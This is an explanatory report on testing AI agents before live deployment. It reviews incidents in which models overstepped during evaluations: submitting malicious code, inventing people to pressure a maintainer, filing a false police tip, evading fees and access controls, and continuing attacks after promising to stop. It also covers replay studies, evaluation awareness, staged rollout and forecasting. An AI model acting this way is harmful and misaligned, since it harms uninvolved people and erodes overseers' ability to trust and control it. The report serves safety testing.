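The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

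Nine in 43 is 21%, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary work. The agents had orders to attack something, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain every case.

Anthropic notes that models do much of their training in simulated environments, so they may tend to assume a situation is fake whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 had no payment card and bought a ticket with a coworker's, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox anyway. A refund agent with the same habit could do the same with a real customer's card if it mistook a live shop for a simulation.

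The evidence linking this behavior to training is only suggestive. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes showed this kind of reckless or dishonest behavior with a simulation as the excuse, and the rate fell during training. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and didn't find one.

### Editing what the model had seen

To find out what drove these actions, Anthropic's researchers cut off recordings of three of the four incidents (all but the one with Opus 4.6) at chosen moments. They then changed something the model had just seen and let it continue. Another model simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Repeating this many times shows how often each change alters what the model does.

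For Mythos 5, the replays started just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

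The only thing that worked was a blunt statement in the output that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that statement, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It had usually recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Evidence of reality therefore had nothing to correct, while evidence about permission did:

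| Added to the recording | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was forbidden | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages look like fractions of 48 replays. If so, the margin of error on a difference between two rows is about ±19 points. The fall from 69% to 23% is far too large to be chance, but the realism cue could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

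The internal research model did act differently when it thought the situation was real. It had stopped in the original run after recognizing a real company, though it did so in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped. When they inserted the thought that the situation was real into its reasoning, it stopped every time.

A tester who varied only realism would have found the problem in one of these three models and learned little about the other two.

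The timing of an instruction also mattered. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one step of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did. A refund limit that appears only at the start of a long conversation could easily lose its effect in the same way.

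### Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI did similar experiments on the July incident. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, the researchers edited its summary to clarify that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was live. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and replayed the task 25 times at each level with simulated responses.

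With about four of the clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement that the situation was real stopped the upload. Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest output, whereas these clarifications were part of a long summary that still described the attack plan. UK AISI's replays also started later, when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and ran for up to 50 turns. UK AISI counted any preparation for an attack as continuing, so a model that looked for another way in might have counted as continuing too.

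In both studies, an explicit prohibition did more to stop the model than evidence that the target was real. The size of the difference is uncertain, because 3 attacks in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. That many attacks after a direct order to stop is still alarming, though UK AISI notes in the model's defense that such orders normally come from the user or the system's instructions, not from the model's own summary.

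### The same behavior in fresh simulations

Replays start partway through, when the model has already done things it shouldn't have, and it may simply be carrying on. Both organizations therefore also built new simulated exercises and ran models through them from the beginning. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. UK AISI counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

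| Model | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of the four models in both tests. The rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 100, which is a good reason not to read either column as a forecast of live behavior. Much of the difference must come from what each test counted. Anthropic's rates may also be high because the model running its exercise tries to provoke bad behavior. UK AISI's rate for Opus 4.8 may be low because most of that model's runs ended early when it reached its text limit.

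Anthropic's 82% comes from 150 runs. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real.

We can't conclude that Mythos 5 is safe whenever it deals with real people, because in the July incidents it called real people and systems fake.

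The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret. In UK AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it far more often and caused much less harm. They may have better values, or they may be better at spotting this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. The harmful behavior of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret too. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It was right, so nobody knows what it would have done on a real network.

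### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

Excluding runs in which the agent called the systems or the people fake in its reasoning can hide harmful behavior. In Anthropic's exercise, this would have removed every harmful run by Mythos 5, and the tester would have reported a harm rate of zero for a model that had already attacked real systems.

An agent's pursuit of its task can lead it to believe that the target is fake. Mythos 5's harmful runs would therefore include that claim whether the belief caused the attack or Mythos 5 was going to attack anyway and needed a reason. The edited recordings favor the second explanation, because making the evidence more realistic changed Mythos 5's statements but not its actions.

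Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly when misreading it offered no advantage. Anthropic separately showed each piece of output from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labeled new evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file.

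If you ask the model directly, its answers vary with how you frame the question. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers that admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. UK AISI found that six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed, but only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

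An agent's promise to stop doesn't mean much either. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it went on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. People's statements that they wouldn't shock a mouse were also poor predictors of what people do, but unlike the model, those people weren't facing the choice when they answered.

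In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it said.

What a model says about its situation can be informative. The research model stopped every time it reasoned that the target was real, so for that model the stated belief seems to have had some influence. But such statements should not determine which runs count. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because models occasionally say so during real work.

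### Vary realism, authorization and stakes separately

The refund shop can learn more by changing the sandbox and watching what the agent does. Three things are worth changing:

- **Realism:** whether orders have placeholder names and round prices, or look like the shop's real records with personal details replaced.
- **Authorization:** whether the refund limit appears only in the opening instructions, or again at the moment of payment.
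- **Stakes:** whether the refund is for $20 or $800.

The shop should change these separately. If it made the records more realistic and repeated the limit in the same week, it couldn't tell which change helped. With Opus 4.7, a tester who added the business record and the access notice together might well have credited realism for an improvement that came from the notice.

There are eight combinations. Suppose the shop runs 100 different requests through each, all of them requests that the agent should send to a manager, and counts how often the agent pays anyway:

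| Limit stated | Refund | Placeholder records | Realistic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start only | $20 | 12% | 11% |
| At the start only | $800 | 9% | 4% |
| Again at payment | $20 | 2% | 2% |
| Again at payment | $800 | 1% | 1% |

The average rate is about 5%, which describes none of these situations well. Repeating the limit cuts the rate from 9% to 1.5%. With 400 runs in each group, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the effect is clearly real. The average is 4.5% with realistic records and 6% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

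In the second row, the agent may be more careful with large refunds when the records look real, but with 100 runs in each cell, the gap between 9% and 4% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The shop would need several hundred more runs in those two cells to find out. Whatever the result, it should report all eight rates and the number of runs behind each, since someone who plans to use the agent only for small refunds needs the first and third rows.

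A realism comparison that shows no effect can mean that the agent behaves the same either way, or that it recognized both versions as simulations. The shop can check by giving a model a mix of sandbox and real logs and asking which are which. If the model can't do better than guessing, the sandbox is probably realistic enough for this purpose. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace for coding agents that passed this kind of check. None of the models they tested could reliably tell the simulation's records from those of real use, although two could distinguish tests from real use in other comparisons when asked.

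The extra realism should come from better records and better simulated customers. A live connection would also make the sandbox more convincing, but it would let the agent's mistakes reach real people, as happened in the July tests.

Tests with only short, solvable requests would probably have missed the behavior in these incidents. The runs Anthropic investigated involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and the models tended to overstep after the permitted routes had failed. So the shop should include long conversations and requests that the agent can't settle within its rules, such as a refund to a closed bank account for a customer who refuses store credit.

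The test should include broken tasks both with and without an acceptable way to give up. When Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, the model ended the task within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target went offline. A refund agent may benefit more from always being able to hand a case to a person than from another warning about the refund limit.

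## Move to live use in small steps and bound the rare failures

An agent can behave live just as it did in the sandbox and still cause a disaster, because the result also depends on the software around it and the people who install it. For example, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American stocks, lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders on the morning of August 1, 2012.

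### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in its 2013 *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

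Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

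Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, because the flag then began to switch on Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders once the account passed it.

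The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

A test of the new code alone would have passed, because the new code worked. The failure occurred only when a flagged order reached a server that still had the old code. To find it, Knight would have had to test the installed system, for example by sending a flagged order through each of the eight servers and comparing the orders that went in with those that came out. Random sampling would have been less reliable, since if the router was equally likely to send an order to any server, ten test orders would all have missed the eighth server about a quarter of the time.

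Knight installed the code in stages, starting on July 27. But the exchange's program didn't begin until August 1, so the early stages probably tested little. Knight needed to limit how many orders could go wrong, but the stages only limited how many servers had the new code.

The refund shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose an old overnight script pays any refund marked "pending", and the new agent uses that word for refunds that are waiting for the manager's approval. The agent would pass every sandbox test that didn't include the script. On the agent's first night live, the script would pay refunds that nobody had approved.

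### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. Their review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

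The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers testing and release in more detail. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU, which appears in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A firm that trades by algorithm must:

1. Test the algorithm in an environment separate from the live one.
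2. Check that it works with the systems of each exchange it will use.
3. Have a designated person authorize the release and any substantial update.
4. Set limits before release on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of exchanges.
5. Automatically block orders outside set limits, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on.
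6. Monitor trading in real time, with someone independent of the trader also watching.
7. Be able to cancel all unfilled orders immediately.

The firm must also run yearly stress tests at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The British text last changed on October 23, 2025, in the article on annual self-assessment, but the wording of the articles behind the seven steps has not changed since January 2021.

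The automatic cut-off in step 5 would have helped Knight most. The 212 orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. Even a generous cap of 1,000 trades per order would have prevented about 95% of them, without anyone needing to know that Power Peg existed.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Limits matter because a test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

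| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but they can't show that it is far below. The agent may never fail, or it may fail dozens of times a day if it runs thousands of times a day.

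The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Repeating the same tasks adds little evidence if failures depend mostly on the request. In that case, if the 300 runs are 30 requests repeated ten times, the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Runs count toward n only if the failure could have happened in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this can affect an estimated failure rate. The company's July 2026 review of about 141,000 security-test transcripts found three break-ins to outside systems, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in transcripts that the review had missed, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from training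 and from tests unrelated to security.

Those two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mostly because so few of the added transcripts involved attacking anything with an open internet connection. The refund shop should likewise count requests by type. If only 200 of its 10,000 clean requests were for large refunds, the bound for those is 1.5%.

Like a sandbox test, a live trial can't rule out rare failures. If a month goes by without a failure, the upper bound for the next month is about three failures at the same volume, whether the agent handles 1,000 requests a month or a million. Three failures may be acceptable if they are late refunds, but not if they are leaks of customers' bank details.

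Trading strategies with small, steady gains and rare large losses are especially likely to pass a short trial. Selling insurance against a market crash works roughly this way. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in a normal month but has a 3% chance each month of losing half its money. It loses about 0.5% a month on average, yet it has an 83% chance of getting through a six-month trial without a losing month. If it does, its steady gains will give it a very high Sharpe ratio, and an investor who tries several strategies and keeps the one with the best ratio may well choose it.

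An agent can have the same pattern of results. Suppose the refund agent earns $2 on a typical request but causes a $10,000 loss once in every 4,000. It loses 50 cents per request on average, but 78% of trials with 1,000 requests would end with a $2,000 profit and none of the large losses.

The shop would break even at one such loss in 5,000 requests, and it would need 15,000 clean requests to show that the actual rate is lower. If a payment limit capped each loss at $500, the break-even rate would be one in 250, and 750 clean requests would be enough. Limiting the damage from each failure often takes much less work than proving that failures are rare.

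### When outsiders bear the cost

A payment limit protects the shop's money but doesn't protect other people. A trader who tries a strategy with a small account mainly risks that account. Trading can sometimes hurt others too. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. But those investors had chosen to trade, while an agent's trial can harm people who have no connection with the company running it.

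Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several actions Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around fees or access controls to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for reading web pages.

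The best-known case came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to report seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

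Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had never reached them, and they had found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four break-ins and says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of what happened, but it is weak evidence about the risk. The tip did little damage partly because the police website treated it as spam, which Anthropic had no control over.

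The company attributes most of the other cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. For example, one model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Bot Mutiny, the new tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested them. That is a good start, but the test covered known cases, and the next failure may look different.

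Knight had made a similar mistake in 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look broadly at whether others could also send bad orders, and the SEC criticized it for preventing only that exact problem.

### Choosing between a realistic test and a contained one

Testing an agent on the live internet shows how it deals with real websites, but its mistakes can do real harm. A sealed sandbox prevents most of that harm but is less realistic.

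Testers have recently moved toward containment. Anthropic notes that UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard practice in its cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision, and use a monitor to end any run that goes outside the permitted scope.

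Testers should also give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. If the agent finds that it does have access, it may start to doubt that anything it sees is real.

These precautions were for cybersecurity tests, but the false police tip came from a routine browsing test. Testers therefore can't assume that only dangerous-looking tasks need containment.

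How much realism a test needs depends on what the tester wants to learn. A copy of the police website would have shown just as well that Haiku 4.5 might submit a false tip, without involving the police. Live access adds the most when the tester needs to know how outside people and systems respond. Letting an agent read live pages but not submit forms isn't completely safe. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview found a script on a university server that returned any requested file, and used the script to find a flaw that let it run commands on the server.

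The refund shop could test the agent with employees who agree to buy products and request refunds to their own cards. The agent would use the real payment system, and any mistake would affect someone who knew about the test. Employees are friendlier and better informed than most customers, so this would mainly test the payment system.

### Four stages for the refund agent

After sandbox testing, the shop could release its agent in four stages. The numbers below are only an example. A shop whose agent could do more damage would need more clean requests at each stage.

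| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on after | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Read live requests and log what it would do, while staff handle them | 3,000 requests without a dangerous proposal | It proposes a dangerous action, such as paying a stranger |
| Act with approval | Send messages and refunds that staff have approved | 1,000 requests without a dangerous proposal | It proposes a dangerous action, or staff approve a planted error |
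| Act under limits | Pay up to $50 per refund and $1,000 a day in total | 2,000 requests, plus some weeks for late complaints | It does anything dangerous, or gets fewer than 400 of 500 requests right |
| Widen | Handle twice as many requests, or pay larger refunds | The same checks after each increase | Any earlier rule applies, or the added requests lose money |

The shop should write down its stopping rules before the trial starts, since a manager who has spent months on the agent will be tempted to explain away a bad week. A single dangerous action is enough to stop the trial. Ordinary mistakes are certain to occur, so they need a threshold, such as fewer than 400 correct in a batch of 500. An agent that is right 84% of the time would fall below that threshold in less than 1% of batches, while one that is right 78% of the time would do so in about 85%.

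The observation stage poses almost no risk to customers, but only the approval stage shows how they react to the agent. At $1.50 per check, reviewing 1,000 requests costs $1,500 if each needs only one check. When staff block a dangerous action, the shop should count it as a failure of the agent, since nobody will be there to block it later.

Reviewers also get tired and start approving everything. To check their attention, the shop can plant some bad refunds that the payment system won't carry out. Even if the shop plants 20 and staff catch them all, staff could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors.

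In the third stage, the payment system must enforce the limits, because an agent can ignore or work around a limit that appears only in its instructions. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay 20 refunds of $50 every minute. If staff took 45 minutes to stop it, as Knight's did, the shop would lose $45,000. The daily limit would stop the refunds after one minute.

A spending limit doesn't prevent false or abusive messages, so the shop also needs a list of permitted actions. The shop might allow the agent to write only to the customer who made the request and pay only the card used for the order. A list of banned actions is riskier, as the police form showed, because whoever writes it has to anticipate everything that could go wrong.

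Someone must be able to switch the agent off at any hour, and when it malfunctions they should do so before looking for the cause. Knight's router kept sending orders while its staff investigated. The shop should practice the shutdown, including how to handle half-finished refunds. While the agent is off, requests should go to staff, not to an older version of the agent that nobody has tested with the current systems. When Knight tried to undo its release, it spread the fault to seven more servers.

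After a dangerous failure, the shop should fix the cause, look for other ways the same kind of failure could occur, and start counting clean requests from zero. It should also restart the count when the vendor changes the model or the agent begins to handle a new type of request. If the volume doubles, the earlier evidence still counts, but the number of failures consistent with it also doubles. After a clean month of 2,000 requests, a month of 4,000 could bring as many as six failures.

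## Calculate the discount

A firm that moves to live use in stages still has to discount its test results to decide whether the first stage is worth paying for. Investors often do this very simply, by cutting a backtested Sharpe ratio in half.

### Why halving is a poor rule

Harvey and Liu argue in *Backtesting* that halving every Sharpe ratio is a serious mistake, because weak results need a larger cut than strong ones. They first calculate the chance that a single worthless strategy would look at least as good as the one tested, then raise that chance to account for the number of strategies tried. The discounted ratio is the one that a single worthless strategy would have this higher chance of reaching.

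A worthless strategy has a 0.08% chance of reaching an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years. If a researcher tries 200 such strategies independently, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 15%. A single worthless strategy has the same 15% chance of reaching 0.32, so Harvey and Liu cut the ratio from 0.75 to 0.32, a reduction of nearly 60%. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 1.5 would fall only to about 1.3, a cut of about 13%, because 200 worthless strategies would almost never produce a 1.5 by luck.

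After allowing for similarities between strategies, they found that ratios below 0.4 nearly always need a cut of more than 50%, while those above 1.0 need at most 25%. The length of the record also matters. With only ten years of data and 100 attempts, their program cuts a ratio of 0.91 by 52%.

The discount also depends on how bad a false discovery would be. Harvey and Liu give an example with six strategies, five of which pass an ordinary statistical test. Only one still passes under a strict correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. Four pass under a lenient correction, which limits the share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu consider the strict correction suitable for a space mission but prefer the lenient one for investing. A shop could likewise use a lenient correction to choose between two greetings and a strict one to decide whether an agent may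 pay strangers.

These cuts correct only for luck. Harvey and Liu's examples leave out trading costs, which would reduce the ratios further. A 50% cut would have been too small for the bank strategies described earlier, whose median Sharpe ratio fell 73%, and slightly too large for the value funds, which kept about 60% of the paper return.

### Regulators ask for labels

American rules on advertising simulated returns don't set a percentage discount. Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, explains that the SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers defines "hypothetical performance" as results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved, including backtests and targets. Advisers may advertise such results if they have procedures to ensure the results suit the audience's likely finances and goals, and if they give the audience enough information to understand them.

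According to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), the rule doesn't prescribe how to calculate performance. But an adviser who shows a return before fees must also show the return after fees, for the same period and by the same method.

Brokers may soon have similar rules. Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026) describes a proposal from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. The proposal would generally keep projected returns out of material for a mass retail audience. A broker can't expect such a projection to suit everyone who sees it.

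The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed banning advertisements of simulated results in 1980. The following year it instead required a warning that such results "have certain inherent limitations", according to the *Code of Federal Regulations*. The CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) added that the warning must appear right next to the results, not just on the cover page. The agency refused to exempt wealthy and experienced investors because it wasn't clear that they could always recognize unexplained results as simulated. It also prohibits advertisements that mention only the winning trades when the adviser recommended losing ones too.

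An agent vendor could follow the same principles by labeling every sandbox score as one, disclosing the versions that did badly and subtracting the cost of checking from the savings it reports. That would make the vendor's claims much easier to judge, but the shop would still have to estimate live performance itself.

### OpenAI's scored forecasts

Developers can estimate the discount by making forecasts from a simulation and comparing them with what happens in live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method called Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply and had a new model write one. A grading model then measured how often the new replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts.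 After the new model's release, they counted the same behaviors in live use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. On average, the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of 1.75. For a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, that means a true rate of about 6 or about 18. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average factor rose to 2.44. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a few large misses raise the average.

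Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled. No single multiplier would have corrected all 20 forecasts, because 12 were too low and seven too high.

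The method was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older tests seven times. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, they were right 20 and 16 times, respectively.

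However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A shop that replaces one version of its agent with another should therefore start from the old version's live record and use the sandbox mainly to look for large changes.

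Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the replay, not from users making new kinds of requests. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations, which should have reproduced its live rates. Without the errors this revealed, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they differed between models, though OpenAI's adjustments to the live system may explain some of that. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

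The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after release but before looking at the live results, and later corrected two mistakes that had both favored its method. Readers can check this history because the team registered its forecasts publicly. A team that keeps its forecasts private could easily forget the ones that failed.

Replaying real conversations also largely keeps a model from recognizing a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

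OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehavior was higher, about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed they would notice it only if it appeared at least ten times.

### How far the method reaches agents

An agent with tools is harder to replay, because its actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A language model simulated the tools, so the new agent couldn't damage real files or services.

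To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

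A session can look real and still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions, and the rates of misbehavior were close to the live ones. This is encouraging, but the average error of 1.75 comes from ordinary chat, and the paper doesn't compare any forecast for a new coding agent with that agent's later live record.

The chat method also generates only one reply per conversation, so for a refund agent it could show an improper offer but not what the customer does next. The shop could still use the method during the observation stage to write down a forecast for each kind of failure, then score those forecasts at the next stage. After a few releases, the shop would know how far off its forecasts tend to be.

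### One success rate, corrected

For a success rate, a paired trial gives a more direct correction. Suppose a developer picks the best of twenty configurations, which scored about 79%, and retests it on 1,000 fresh sandbox tasks. It now scores 70%. The retest removes the luck of selection but not the sandbox's own errors. To measure those, the developer runs the agent on 50 other tasks, once in the sandbox and once live:

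| | Passes live | Fails live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the sandbox | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Fails in the sandbox | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 27 | 23 | 50 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the score on the 1,000 fresh tasks, which is 70%.
2. Find the average difference in the paired trial. The agent passed eight fewer tasks live, out of 50, so the difference is −16 percentage points.
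3. Add the two. The estimate for live use is 54%.
4. Work out the margin of error. Count each task as −1 if it passed only in the sandbox, +1 if it passed only live, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 12/50 − 0.16², or 0.214. Dividing by 50 gives 0.0043. The sandbox score adds 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 0.0002. The square root of the total is 0.067, and 1.96 times that is about 0.13.

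The developer can therefore expect a live success rate of 54%, give or take 13 points. The 50 live runs alone would have given the same estimate, give or take 14 points, so the sandbox testing added about as much precision as five more live runs would have.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. Running a million sandbox tasks would reduce the margin only from 13.1 to 12.8 points, while increasing the pairs from 50 to 100 would reduce it to about 10.

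The two estimates match because the agent happened to score 70% on both sets of sandbox tasks. If it had scored 75% on the 1,000 tasks, the corrected estimate would have been 59%. The 50 paired tasks would then have looked harder than usual, and the correction would have allowed for that.

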